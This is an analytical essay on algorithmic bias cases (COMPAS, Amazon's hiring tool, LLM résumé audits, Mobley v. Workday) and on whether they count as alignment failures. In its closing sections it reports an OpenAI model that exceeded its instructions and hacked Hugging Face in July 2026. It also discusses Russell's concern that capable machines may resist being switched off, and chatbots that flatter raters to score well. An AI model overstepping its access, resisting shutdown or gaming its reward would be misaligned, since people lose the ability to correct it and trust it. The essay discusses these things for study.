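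In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) tested whether COMPAS was more accurate than ordinary people. They recruited 400 participants online and gave each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from the Broward data, listing sex, age, the current charge and previous adult and juvenile offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and learned after every answer whether they were right. Their average accuracy was 62 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also found that a linear formula using only age and the number of past crimes did nearly as well as COMPAS.

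The company, by then called Equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 answers concern a defendant's needs and do not affect the risk score. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, the company said the score actually uses six inputs. Dressel and Farid replied that their comparison held regardless of how many inputs COMPAS used. *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* countered that the algorithm was more accurate than individual people and as good as 20 people together.

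Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got almost the same result, with people right 64 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65 per cent. They suspected that the task had been unusually easy for the participants, who, unlike a judge, saw only the most useful facts and got immediate feedback. So they also tried three other sets of predictions. Only 11 per cent of defendants were arrested again for a violent crime. In predicting who would be, COMPAS was right 89 per cent of the time, and people were right 83 per cent of the time with feedback and 60 per cent without it.

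The 89 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because predicting that nobody would be violent would also score 89 per cent. Lin and his co-authors therefore checked how well people and programs ranked defendants by risk. In one state's data, with more facts about each person, the half whom participants thought riskiest contained 58 per cent of the recidivists, barely better than chance, compared with 74 per cent for the half that the LSI-R ranked riskiest. The 2018 authors contested the new results, Scientific American reported, though neither side claimed that people or algorithms came close to perfect prediction. Perfect prediction is therefore not a realistic way to resolve the conflict between the measures.

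These comparisons make COMPAS a poor example of what sophisticated machine learning can do, but it is still useful to Christian, who presents it as the latest in a line of parole formulas that began in the 1920s. The conflict between fairness measures that he describes would arise even for a formula with two inputs, so complexity and opacity can't be its cause. Readers can learn much less from COMPAS about systems like the boat in CoastRunners, which found a way to score points that its designer had never considered.

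Secrecy has nevertheless made some of ProPublica's claims hard to check. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* describes an attempt to reconstruct parts of the formula from public data. The company's description implied that the score changed linearly with age, but the researchers found that it did not appear to. After allowing for this, they found that the score did not necessarily depend on race. ProPublica had adjusted for age using only three bands, so its figure of 45 per cent may partly reflect differences in age. The reconstruction also suggested that COMPAS scores may often be wrong because of errors in computing them, which neither a better objective nor more training data would fix.

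Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had applied their two-year rule unevenly. They dropped people with less than two years of records unless police had arrested them again. The data therefore contain too many recidivists, which inflates the base rates and Christian's 61 per cent. The false positive and false negative rates are largely unaffected, because the reporters calculated each of them within a group of people who had the same outcome.

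The measured disparity also depends on the length of the follow-up. Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, compared how soon police arrested black and white defendants in the same risk category. They found no significant difference at first, but one emerged among low-risk defendants after about nine months, and it remained when they compared people with identical scores. In ProPublica's two-year table, police arrested 35 per cent of black defendants with low scores and 29 per cent of white ones. Han, Greenewald and Shah suggest that unequal access to housing, jobs and social support may explain the difference. Heavier policing could produce the same pattern, since their study also counts new arrests.

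## Hiring tools: learning to repeat past decisions

An employer may want a program to find good employees, but its records show whom it hired, much as a court that wants to predict crime has records of arrests. Popular accounts of Amazon's recruiting tool often say that it learned to discriminate by copying the company's past decisions. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because Amazon has never disclosed what its engineers trained the tool to predict.

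### What Reuters reported

Almost everything public about the tool comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters investigation that relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. Work began in 2014. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, set out to build software that would search the web for promising candidates and review their résumés. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products on Amazon. One source said the company wanted to put in 100 résumés, get back the top five and hire those people.

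The team built 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and trained them on résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. Each model learned to recognise about 50,000 terms. Skills that most technical applicants listed, such as programming languages, made little difference to the score, but verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés, raised it.

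By 2015 Amazon had noticed that the scores for software developers and other technical staff were not gender-neutral. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and it marked down graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers edited the models to treat those terms as neutral, but the models could still disadvantage women in other ways.

The tool also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were close to random. Executives lost hope, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The company kept a much weaker version for chores such as removing duplicate profiles. According to one of Dastin's sources, a new team in Edinburgh was trying again, this time with a focus on diversity.

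Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Both statements could be true if Amazon doesn't count looking at a ranking as evaluating someone. Nobody outside the company can tell whether any woman missed out on a job because of the tool.

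Amazon has not published a paper about the tool or released any of its data, and no outsider has audited it. The AI Incident Database sensibly uses "allegedly" in the title of its entry on the case. The entry includes press articles such as Tech.co's *Is Tech Doomed To Reflect The Worst In All Of Us?* (2018).

### Too few women, or the wrong thing to copy

Popular accounts tend to merge two explanations for the bias in Amazon's hiring tool. One is coverage, since few of the résumés came from women. The other is the target (what the label recorded), since the tool learned to favour people like those Amazon had chosen before.

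"Biased data" can mean either. Meyer (2018), in *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System*, cited the case as an example of the fear that machine learning will reinforce biases in its data. Bika, in *Don't blame AI for gender bias*, an article for a company that sells recruiting software, also blamed the data and wrote that the tool had learned from "successful" and "unsuccessful" résumés. The right explanation depends on what the label was, but Dastin mentions no such labels and reports only that the models learned patterns from past résumés.

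Suppose the label was whether Amazon hired the applicant, and that 900 men and 100 women applied. If recruiters hired 10 per cent of each group, they hired 90 men and 10 women. A résumé with the word "women's" on it was then as likely to succeed as any other, so the model should not learn to penalise the word, even though most applicants were men.

A shortage of women could still mislead the tool by chance. If only 20 of the résumés contained "women's", the probability that recruiters hired none of those applicants would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. The tool would then learn that the word predicts rejection. This would almost never happen with 200 such résumés, so collecting more would be a good remedy.

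But if recruiters hired 10 per cent of the men and only 5 per cent of equally qualified women, the word "women's" would really predict rejection. More résumés of the same kind would only strengthen the pattern the tool learns. If 900 women had applied, recruiters would have hired 45 of them, which is still 5 per cent. A tool with a perfect score would reject exactly the women the recruiters rejected, so by the perfect-score test the harm would remain.

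The tool might also have had no record of rejections. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Goodman argues that software that looks for résumés resembling those in its training set is virtually certain to reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce. If 90 of the 100 engineers in the training set are men, the word "women's" will be rare even if the company hired without prejudice. Adding résumés from women engineers would help in this case, but the tool would still measure resemblance rather than ability.

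The near-random results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the tool simply copied past decisions. Amazon had presumably not spent ten years hiring unqualified people, so a tool that copied its decisions accurately would not have recommended them. With 500 models and 50,000 terms in each, the team had about 25 million combinations of model and term, and many of the patterns must have been accidental. But if the treatment of the word "women's" had been purely accidental, some models should have favoured it and others penalised it, and Dastin's sources described only penalties. The penalty for the two colleges might have reflected the subjects they taught, but that wouldn't explain the penalty for the chess club.

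The training target seems a more likely explanation than a shortage of women's résumés alone, but this is an inference, because nobody outside Amazon has seen the label.

### Why deleting "women's" was not enough

The engineers couldn't rely on their edit because of the redundant encodings that Christian describes. In a passage that SuperSummary reproduces, he writes that "it's not enough to simply be blind to the sensitive attribute".

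Deleting the word "women's" from résumés can leave other terms that indicate an applicant's sex. In a hypothetical set of résumés, half from men and half from women, four such terms remain, perhaps the names of sports or student societies, and each is twice as common on women's résumés as on men's. If the terms occur independently within each sex, each one that appears doubles the odds that the applicant is a woman. A résumé with all four has odds of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94 per cent.

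The four terms can put women at a disadvantage even if the tool never works out anyone's sex. If past recruiters hired fewer women, each term is associated with rejection, so training attaches a small penalty to each, and the penalties add up. Retraining the tool after deleting "women's" may even increase them, because the four terms then account for differences that the deleted word used to explain. Engineers could check all 50,000 terms and remove those that are more common for one sex, but they would lose much useful information about people's experience.

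Redundant encodings explain why the repair was unreliable, but not why the tool marked women down in the first place. If the label had measured ability fairly, and the men and women in the training data had been equally able, the tool could have read the word "women's" without learning to penalise it.

### How the popular books explain such tools

The description on Christian's page for *The Alignment Problem* says that systems "cull résumés until, years later, we discover that they have inherent gender biases". It doesn't name Amazon, and it would be a poor summary of that case. Amazon noticed the problem about a year after the work began, and "inherent" suggests the bias was built into the software rather than learned from the résumés. The causes Christian gives in the book are more useful. Hardt's point about minorities fits the shortage of women's résumés, and Christian's point about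 a biased world fits the record of whom employers chose.

In *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, Shane describes machine learning as trial and error towards a goal that a programmer sets. One of her examples is copying a human's loan decisions. A program with that goal succeeds by matching the lender's decisions, whether or not they were fair, and the same reasoning applies to a program that copies a recruiter's decisions. The description of her TED talk, *The danger of AI is weirder than you think*, states the general danger that AI will do "exactly what we ask it to do".

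Shane also gives a good example of poor coverage in training data. Microsoft's image-recognition software reported sheep in green fields that contained none, and labelled sheep in cars as dogs. She guessed that its training pictures mostly showed sheep in fields. Pictures of sheep in other places would probably correct that mistake.

### Audits of language models that screen résumés

Employers now also use large language models to read applications. Such a model first learns by predicting the next word in a vast quantity of text. Its developers then train it further, in a stage called *post-training*, to make its answers more like the ones they want. It has not learned from a company's hiring records unless somebody adds them. If bias in the text fully explained how these models judge applicants, one would expect them to favour white and male applicants, as American employers have done in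 experiments.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, borrowed their method from those experiments. In one, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms and found that applicants with distinctively white names were 1.6 percentage points more likely to hear back than those with distinctively black names. Gao, Jiang and Yan wrote pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name, matched them to about 6,000 real job postings, and had 14 language models each answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

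Only pairs in which the two applicants got different answers affect the result. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in May 2023, output "yes" for only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and for only the black-named applicant in 443. The difference is 510 of 24,024 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. The same model's gap in favour of men was 1.92 points.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear difference. The two smallest of the nine gaps could be chance results, given how many models were tested. Of the 12 later models with results on gender, ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

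Karvonen and Marks had already found a larger bias in the same direction in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). In a simple test with instructions not to discriminate, the models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always favouring black applicants over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description of its culture made little difference.

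They also tested for redundant encodings by adding membership of an alumni network to résumés without names. The network was at either a historically black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly white one, such as Emory. Models favoured the applicants from the black colleges. The models' explanations never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which changing the applicant's apparent race or gender had reversed the decision, so an employer would not have found the bias by reading the explanations.

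Karvonen and Marks's remedy was to edit what the model computes from the text, without changing the text. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. They averaged these numbers separately for white-coded and black-coded examples, and took the difference between the averages as a direction that corresponds to race. Suppose the averages along that direction are 3 and 7. The edit sets every applicant's value along it to the midpoint, 5, and leaves everything else unchanged. In the four open models they edited, this brought the gaps below 2.5 points. It also reduced the effect of the colleges, even though they had found the direction using other examples. This is good evidence that the colleges had been acting as signs of race. The edited models scored between 0.1 and 3.7 points lower on a general knowledge test.

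### Whether skewed data can explain the newer results

These results don't fit the view that skewed data alone is to blame. GPT-3.5-turbo behaved as that view predicts, but other models also trained on enormous amounts of human writing did not. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training reversed the bias. If so, the developers' choice of which answers to reward mattered at least as much as the original training text.

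They did not test that suggestion, however. They had only one model from 2023, so their evidence for a change between generations depends heavily on it, and the later models may also have learned from different text. Post-training uses examples of good and bad answers, which are arguably data too. The audits do show that nobody can predict the direction of a model's bias just from knowing that society's records favour white men.

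Reports disagree on the direction of the bias. Silicon Canals' *How AI-driven hiring tools are quietly reinforcing the biases* describes résumé-screening models that consistently ranked white and male names above equally qualified black and female ones. Karvonen and Marks's added details suggest that different models and instructions could produce both results. These findings are not evidence against the explanation that Amazon's tool was biased because of its training target, since a company that trained a language model on its own past hires would be using the same target again.

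### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most closely watched legal case concerns Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in federal court in California in February 2023. Financial Express' *'Job application rejected at 1:30 AM'* reports that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and was rejected for all of them. One rejection arrived at 1:30 a.m. on a weekend, which led him to suspect that no person had read his application.

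His main claim is *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let this claim continue because Workday might count as an agent of the employers, but she dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. Four other applicants have since joined him.

On 22 June 2026, Lin rejected most of Workday's latest attempt to dismiss the case. Claims under California's employment law and the federal disability law can proceed, but a claim about Asian American applicants failed on procedural grounds, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). Lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* stressed that this was not a ruling on the merits. As of early July 2026, no court had decided whether the software discriminates.

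In ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*, Workday said that its customers make the hiring decisions and that its tools judge applicants on their qualifications, without considering characteristics such as race or age. Even if that is true, the tools could still discriminate, because other data about an applicant can reveal the same characteristics (redundant encodings). The plaintiffs allege that the software relies on "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, which are more common among people who have been ill or disabled.

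An audit that only swaps names could not detect this, because both applicants in each pair would have the same employment gap, and a tool that rejected both would appear fair. To test the allegation, someone would have to compare how Workday's software treats applicants with and without such gaps, and then establish whether the gaps predict how well people do the job.

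## Whether the bias cases are alignment failures

Christian discusses COMPAS, sexist word vectors and face analysis in a book called *The Alignment Problem*, but he never sets out an argument that they belong there. He told Wiblin and Harris that he had sidestepped debate as far as he could. He would tell readers "a bunch of stories", and by the end they would have come to the conclusion by themselves. This makes the book pleasant to read, but it gives a sceptical reader no premises to dispute. Judging by the book and the interview, his argument goes roughly like this:

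1. An alignment failure is a gap between what people want a system to do and what it does.
2. The bias cases show such gaps.
3. These gaps have causes and remedies in common with the failures that researchers expect from much more capable systems.
4. Research on fairness and research on AI safety are therefore parts of one problem.

The argument for calling the bias cases alignment failures depends mostly on the claim about common causes. A leaking roof and a biased risk score both fall short of what people want, but that does not put roofing and statistics in the same research field.

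### Christian's reasons

Christian had the idea before he had much evidence for it, and about half the people he tried it on disagreed. Dario Amodei agreed, and told Christian that people underappreciated how "even at a technical level, these are really intimately related problems". Amodei had worked on the technical problems himself, so his opinion carries some weight. But Christian named him as the interviewee whose overall view was closest to his own, so his agreement isn't much of an independent check.

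Christian's better reason comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Amodei co-wrote. Christian gave two examples of the practical problems he meant. One is robustness to "distributional shift", which means that a system keeps working in situations unlike those in its training data. The other is transparency, or being able to find out why a system produced its answer. Both have counterparts among the bias cases. A gender classifier that works on the faces in a benchmark but fails on a different mix of faces is not robust to distributional shift, and nobody outside Northpointe could see how COMPAS reached a score.

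*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is about accidents, which it defines broadly enough to include many bias cases. Raji and Dobbe (2024) quote the definition in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*: a designer had an objective or task in mind, but the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". Google's photo labels fit this definition easily, since it doesn't require the system to be intelligent or to have goals of its own.

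Christian also expected advanced AI to grow out of present methods. He told Wiblin and Harris that what was coming would come "in familiar terms". If he is right, today's faults are likely to recur in later systems. Wiblin associated a different view with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that capabilities might leap ahead very quickly and that present methods could never be made safe. Christian did not share this view, although he wanted more people to work on that possibility. Someone who holds it has much less reason to think that we can learn anything about superintelligence from a court's risk score.

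### Whether every defect is a misalignment

The term "alignment failure" is too broad if it covers any gap between what people want and what a system does. The bias cases would certainly qualify, but so would every spreadsheet bug and any kettle that switches off before the water boils, though nobody calls such a kettle misaligned. A reader would learn nothing about any of these cases from the label.

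Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote the 2016 paper, proposed a much narrower definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), under which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is *trying* to do what the operator wants. He gives the example of a human assistant who goes out to buy apples because he believes his employer likes them, when she prefers oranges. The assistant is mistaken but still aligned with her, because he was trying to get her what she wanted. Teaching him about her tastes would make him more useful but no more aligned. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called this property "intent alignment". He said an AI would lack it if, for example, it wanted the world to contain a lot of paperclips when humanity wants to flourish.

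Few of the bias cases count as misalignment in Christiano's sense. At worst, Google's app resembles the assistant who bought apples, since it had too little information to tell the right answer from the wrong one. Unlike the assistant, though, the app wasn't trying to please anybody. COMPAS adds up weighted factors, so it is hardly trying to do anything either. Christiano notes that alignment becomes hard to talk about at all when a system's capabilities are very low.

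Christiano's definition also has difficulties, some of which he raises himself. Nobody has a precise account of what it means for an AI to "try" to do something. He thinks it is a mistake to say that a system is trying to do whatever its training rewarded. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people are trying to have as many as possible. If researchers can't say exactly what a capable system is trying to do, "trying" is a less reliable way to separate capable systems from simple ones than it first appears.

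He also granted that a broader definition would be defensible. He preferred the narrow one partly because the broad one includes problems that he considered less urgent and expected to need different techniques. That reason concerns how to divide up research. Christian was writing for people who had never heard of the subject, and he could reasonably choose differently, provided he told them he was doing so.

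A definition between the two would use the perfect-score test, counting a harm as misalignment only if it would remain when the system met its objective perfectly. This excludes the kettle, which fails to meet its objective, and a photo app that would work properly with more pictures. It includes a risk score that predicts arrests perfectly and the bicycle that rode in circles, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether the bicycle program was trying to do anything.

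### "Precisely what we asked for"

Christian's own definition of the alignment problem combines a narrow idea with a broad one. In the passage on pages 12 and 13 that SuperSummary reproduces, he first warns that we may get, "in some clever, horrible way, precisely what we asked for", which describes machines that follow instructions too literally. He then defines the problem much more broadly, as getting models to do what we want. A machine can fail to do what we want without following our instructions at all.

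His chapter on representation mostly contains failures in which a system doesn't do what it was asked to do. A company that asks for a gender classifier is asking for correct answers, and it doesn't get them from one that misclassifies about a third of darker-skinned women. The sorcerer's apprentice has the opposite problem, because his servant carries out the order too well.

| Case | Did the developers get what they asked for? |
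|---|---|
| The bicycle | Yes. They rewarded progress towards the goal, and the program made progress on half of every circle |
| Gender classifiers | No. They asked for correct answers and got many wrong ones |
| Google Photos | No, if they asked for correct labels. Perhaps, if they asked only for few errors and treated every error as equally bad |
| COMPAS and arrests | Largely. The company checked its scores against arrests, and they predicted arrests moderately well |
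| A résumé screener trained on past hiring | Yes, to the extent that it copies the recruiters |

Christian could correctly reply that developers give the training process a number to reduce, not a request in words, and that a network that does well on a million pale faces and badly on a few dark ones has reduced that number as asked. This is why "too few examples" and "the wrong weights" can describe the same fault. But by that standard, nearly everything a trained system does is exactly what its developers asked for, including its most ordinary mistakes, so the warning about the apprentice no longer identifies a distinct kind of failure.

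Russell is more careful on this point. On page 59 he calls the aim of accurate perception "unproblematic", because even a safe superintelligent machine would need it. So inaccurate perception, such as a network's failure to recognize darker faces, does not distinguish an unsafe machine from a safe one. His complaint about Google Photos concerns the harm done by acting on a wrong label. Christian's explanation of the same incident may be just as good, but it illustrates a different problem from the one he defines in his introduction.

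### Whose wants count

Whether a system does "what we want" can depend on who "we" are. When an app labels a man a gorilla, the man and the company agree that something has gone wrong. But Northpointe was satisfied with its product, COMPAS, and the courts that kept using it presumably were too, while many defendants had reason to object.

Under some definitions of alignment, a biased tool is aligned if it does what its vendor intended. In *The Artificiality of Alignment*, Jessica Dai quotes one that Bostrom gave to the New York Times, under which AI systems are aligned if they match "what the people building them are seeking to achieve". By that standard COMPAS was aligned, since its builders wanted a score that meant the same thing for every group and more or less got one. Dai objects that intent alignment assumes an intent that is "known, clear, and uncontested". She adds that for the most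 powerful AI models, the "we" whose intent matters is currently private companies, which need to sell what they build.

Raji and Dobbe make a similar objection to the 2016 paper. It defines an accident by what the designer had in mind, which leaves out cases where the designer gains from something that harms other people. Their example is the Netflix Prize, a competition to improve the company's film recommendations. The competition went as Netflix intended and made its recommendations more accurate, but subscribers brought a class action over the exposure of their viewing records. Raji and Dobbe doubt that the company would have given way if the law had not protected such records. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a related complaint about the International AI Safety Report.

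The philosopher Iason Gabriel divides alignment into the technical question of how to build values into a machine and the normative question of which values to build in. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) quotes his distinction between minimalist and maximalist alignment from *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). The minimalist goal is to tie AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes, while the maximalist goal is to align it with the correct or best scheme for a whole society or the world.

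Gabriel's distinction between minimalist and maximalist alignment separates the bias cases rather well. The gorilla label is wrong under any plausible scheme of values, so a minimalist and a maximalist would both condemn it. But COMPAS roughly met a plausible principle of fairness, that the same score should mean the same risk for everyone. A minimalist might therefore accept COMPAS on this point, or at least find it hard to say why not, while a maximalist would first have to decide which measure of fairness is best.

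*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) describes biased parole recommendations, predictive policing and face analysis as cases of "social value misalignment", because these tools fail to meet requirements of fairness or to do "what we as a society want them to do". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report that Gabriel led, lists criminal justice, mortgage lending and employment among the fields where value misalignment has already occurred. Some philosophers therefore agree with Christian in calling such cases alignment failures. But where people disagree, there may be no single thing that society wants.

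Suppose a county committee is choosing between a tool whose scores mean the same thing in every group, a tool with equal false positive rates across groups, and no tool. Three of its members rank the options.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Same meaning | Equal false positives | No tool |
| Public defender | Equal false positives | No tool | Same meaning |
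| Civil-liberties lawyer | No tool | Same meaning | Equal false positives |

The lawyer dislikes scoring people, but dislikes using a different cut-off for each race even more, which equal false positive rates would probably require. Two of the three people prefer "same meaning" to "equal false positives", two prefer "equal false positives" to "no tool", and two prefer "no tool" to "same meaning", so whatever the county chooses, a majority would rather have something else. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that no way of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a few modest conditions and avoid every difficulty of this kind.

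Christian knew that people's preferences conflict. On page 274, in a passage that SuperSummary quotes, he compares future digital assistants to "butlers who are paid on commission", who serve both their owner and the company that made them. He told Wiblin and Harris that he had planned a tenth chapter on people with conflicting preferences, and mentioned Arrow, but the book was already 18 months overdue. The chapter he left out would have explained what kind of alignment failure COMPAS is.

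Some people who care most about the bias cases dislike the word "misalignment" for another reason. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) think it can be a euphemism when a biased decision affects someone's job prospects, credit score or criminal record. They add that "alignment" suggests someone only has to match up two well-defined things, when there is often no agreement on what to align with.

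These disagreements damage the argument because the meaning of "we" changes between its premises and its conclusion. Who "we" are hardly matters in discussions of superintelligence, since almost nobody wants humanity to die out, but it is the most important question in the COMPAS dispute. The bias cases show a gap between a system's behaviour and what some people want, but closing it may require a court or a legislature to choose between those people, which is different from making a machine obey any of them.

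### Causes in common

Critics sometimes underestimate how strong the argument is on causes. One cause of the bias cases is that the training examples don't distinguish the right rule from a wrong one. If nearly all the people in a set of photographs are pale, a network can tell people from apes by skin colour and still score well. Christian gave Wiblin and Harris an example of the same fault in a robot. OpenAI's researchers wanted the robot to move an object to a particular place, but it moved the object to a spot that only looked right from the camera's angle. Christian said the robot had no examples that "teased those two things apart", and he did not regard its behaviour as deception.

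A classifier can find such a shortcut without planning anything. Quanta Magazine's column on aligning AI describes a researcher who was suspicious of an image classifier's excellent results. The program was ignoring the images and classifying the files by how long they took to open, which worked because pictures of different classes were stored in databases with slightly different response times. The labels were correct, and the program met its objective in a way nobody had intended, much as the bicycle did. This supports Christian's view that supervised learning and trial-and-reward learning can fail in the same way.

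Proxy labels also connect the bias cases to alignment. One of the problems in the 2016 paper is *scalable oversight*, which Raji and Dobbe describe as arising when an objective is so vague, or a danger so rare, that checking it frequently is impractical. Developers then use a substitute that is easier to measure. Courts, for example, want to know about crime but can count only arrests. Raji and Dobbe's own example is IBM's Watson, which was meant to advise on cancer treatment at the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The center spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law kept the developers from using patients' records, so they relied on official guidelines and journal articles. The advice was often too general to use, and the system didn't adapt when a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer. No doctor trusted it enough to use it on a patient.

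Chatbot developers have the same difficulty, because helpful and honest answers are hard to measure. They train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer and use it to improve the chatbot. Preference is then a proxy for quality, much as arrest is a proxy for crime. An answer that flatters or misleads a rater can score well, and a more capable system would presumably be better at producing such answers. Dai argues that these training methods produce a chatbot that "sounds good" and may leave its underlying stereotypes in place.

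Russell also proposes very similar remedies for the gorilla label and for a machine that might disable its own off switch. For the gorilla label, he would make the system uncertain about how bad each mistake would be, so that it would leave a doubtful picture unlabelled. A 2020 Quanta Magazine article about his work explains the off-switch remedy with a robot, Robbie, that can book an expensive hotel room for a woman named Harriet. Robbie estimates that the room is worth between −40 and +60 to her.

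If every value in that range is equally likely, booking the room is worth +10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. But the robot can also ask Harriet and let her switch it off. She will say yes only if the room is worth more than 0 to her. The chance of that is 60 per cent, and the room is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Russell and his colleagues proved that such a robot will generally prefer to let Harriet decide unless it is certain what she would do. A robot that knew exactly what she wanted would gain nothing by asking, and one that wrongly thought it knew would book the room without asking.

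The photo app and the robot both hold back because their designs allow for error about what people want. This is better evidence of a shared remedy than anything Christian said in the interview, but it is limited because Harriet is one person. Gabriel and Ghazavi point out that most technical work on alignment deals with one person and one agent. A risk tool that stopped to ask what people wanted would still get different answers from the judge and the public defender.

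### Planning, resistance and repair

The bias cases and the machines Russell fears may pose different dangers, even if their causes overlap. None of the classifiers in the bias cases made plans or resisted correction. Google blocked the gorilla label within a day of the complaint, and outsiders with no special access found the faults in three companies' gender classifiers. By contrast, according to Quanta Magazine's article, Russell believes that as autonomous robots become more intelligent, they will pursue their rewards ruthlessly and "try to stop us from switching them off".

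Gabriel and Ghazavi try to explain what separates autonomous agents from simple tools by borrowing the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a *degree of freedom*, which at its simplest is a switch that the environment can turn on or off. A hammer has no such switch, while a network that learns from its surroundings has an enormous number and can arrive at solutions that surprise its designers. The change from tools to agents is therefore gradual, with face classifiers somewhere in between. But a gradual change can still produce a very large difference, as it does between a puddle and a lake, so the lack of a clear line doesn't show that a risk score has much in common with a superintelligence.

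Russell has a better way of connecting the two. On page 61 he writes that we can't go on "ironing out the major errors in an objective function by trial and error". Machines that are more intelligent and have a more global impact "will not allow us that luxury". On this view the bias cases are evidence about people, so they needn't resemble the catastrophe. Competent developers at rich companies released systems with serious faults and learned about the faults from the public.

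Suppose an objective involves 20 considerations, and its designers have a 95 per cent chance of getting each one right. The chance that they get them all right at the first attempt is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, which leaves a 64 per cent chance of at least one mistake. If they can release the system, wait for complaints and correct it, a mistake is an inconvenience, at least to them. If the first serious mistake makes correction impossible, they face a 64 per cent chance of disaster. The figures are invented, and mistakes may not be independent or equally serious. But the example shows why the same rate of error could be tolerable for a photo app and intolerable for a machine that controls a power grid.

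The bias cases are good evidence that developers make such mistakes, but no evidence that future machines will prevent people from correcting those mistakes. Russell has to establish that separately, by arguing that a machine pursuing a fixed goal has a reason to keep itself switched on. According to Bristow and colleagues, the ethics and alignment camps perhaps disagree most about how likely uncontrollable AI is. Someone who thinks it is impossible can therefore accept everything Christian writes about COMPAS and Google Photos without becoming more worried about superintelligence.

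Trial and error also doesn't fix every bias case. Robert Williams can't get back his 30 hours in custody. Auditors found the unequal errors in COMPAS, but no repair followed because people disagreed about what would count as one. And audits help only if somebody carries them out and acts on the results.

In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Russell mentions on page 57 that Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic behaviour. Raji and Dobbe focus instead on the people. The safety driver was distracted by her phone, and Uber's managers could review what their drivers did but, according to the US accident investigators, "rarely did so". The investigators blamed an inadequate safety culture. The car was easy to correct, but the people responsible for correcting it weren't paying attention. That weakness doesn't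 depend on the machine's intelligence and would be at least as dangerous with a more capable one.

Dai connects present harms with future ones in a similar way. She argues that every route to extinction passes through a society that relies on algorithms for important decisions and gives them access to resources. Cases from courts and hospitals are therefore "instructive", because they show how people come to hand over such decisions. In criminal justice, she notes, an algorithm might reduce the number of people in jail without reducing racial disparities. Her argument gives popular writers a reason to use COMPAS in a book about catastrophe even if COMPAS doesn't resemble a superintelligence. But it attributes the danger more to institutions than to machine learning, which differs from Christian's claim about a shared technical project.

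### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

When Russell and Christian wrote, they had few good examples of a real system that went beyond its instructions and did damage. The boat and the bicycle were vivid examples of systems pursuing an objective, but they were simulations and harmed nobody. The court scores and photo labels harmed real people without any system pursuing an objective. Russell's social-media feed was meant to show a system that pursued an objective and harmed real people, but the example depended on a disputed account of how feeds work.

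A writer today has a better example of an alignment failure than the bias cases. In July 2026 an OpenAI model went beyond its instructions and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

This counts as an alignment failure on nearly any of the competing definitions. The model didn't do what people wanted. It is also natural to describe it as trying to do something OpenAI didn't want, whereas "trying" didn't fit COMPAS. A post of 3 August 2026 on how to evaluate the model responsible links to Christiano's 2018 definition, which he wrote with this sort of case in mind.

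The incident also bears on Dai's claim that people must first decide to give AI systems access to resources. OpenAI chose to run the model, but nobody decided to let it into Hugging Face. But a model can exceed its instructions without preventing anyone from switching it off, so the incident doesn't show that trial and error has stopped working.

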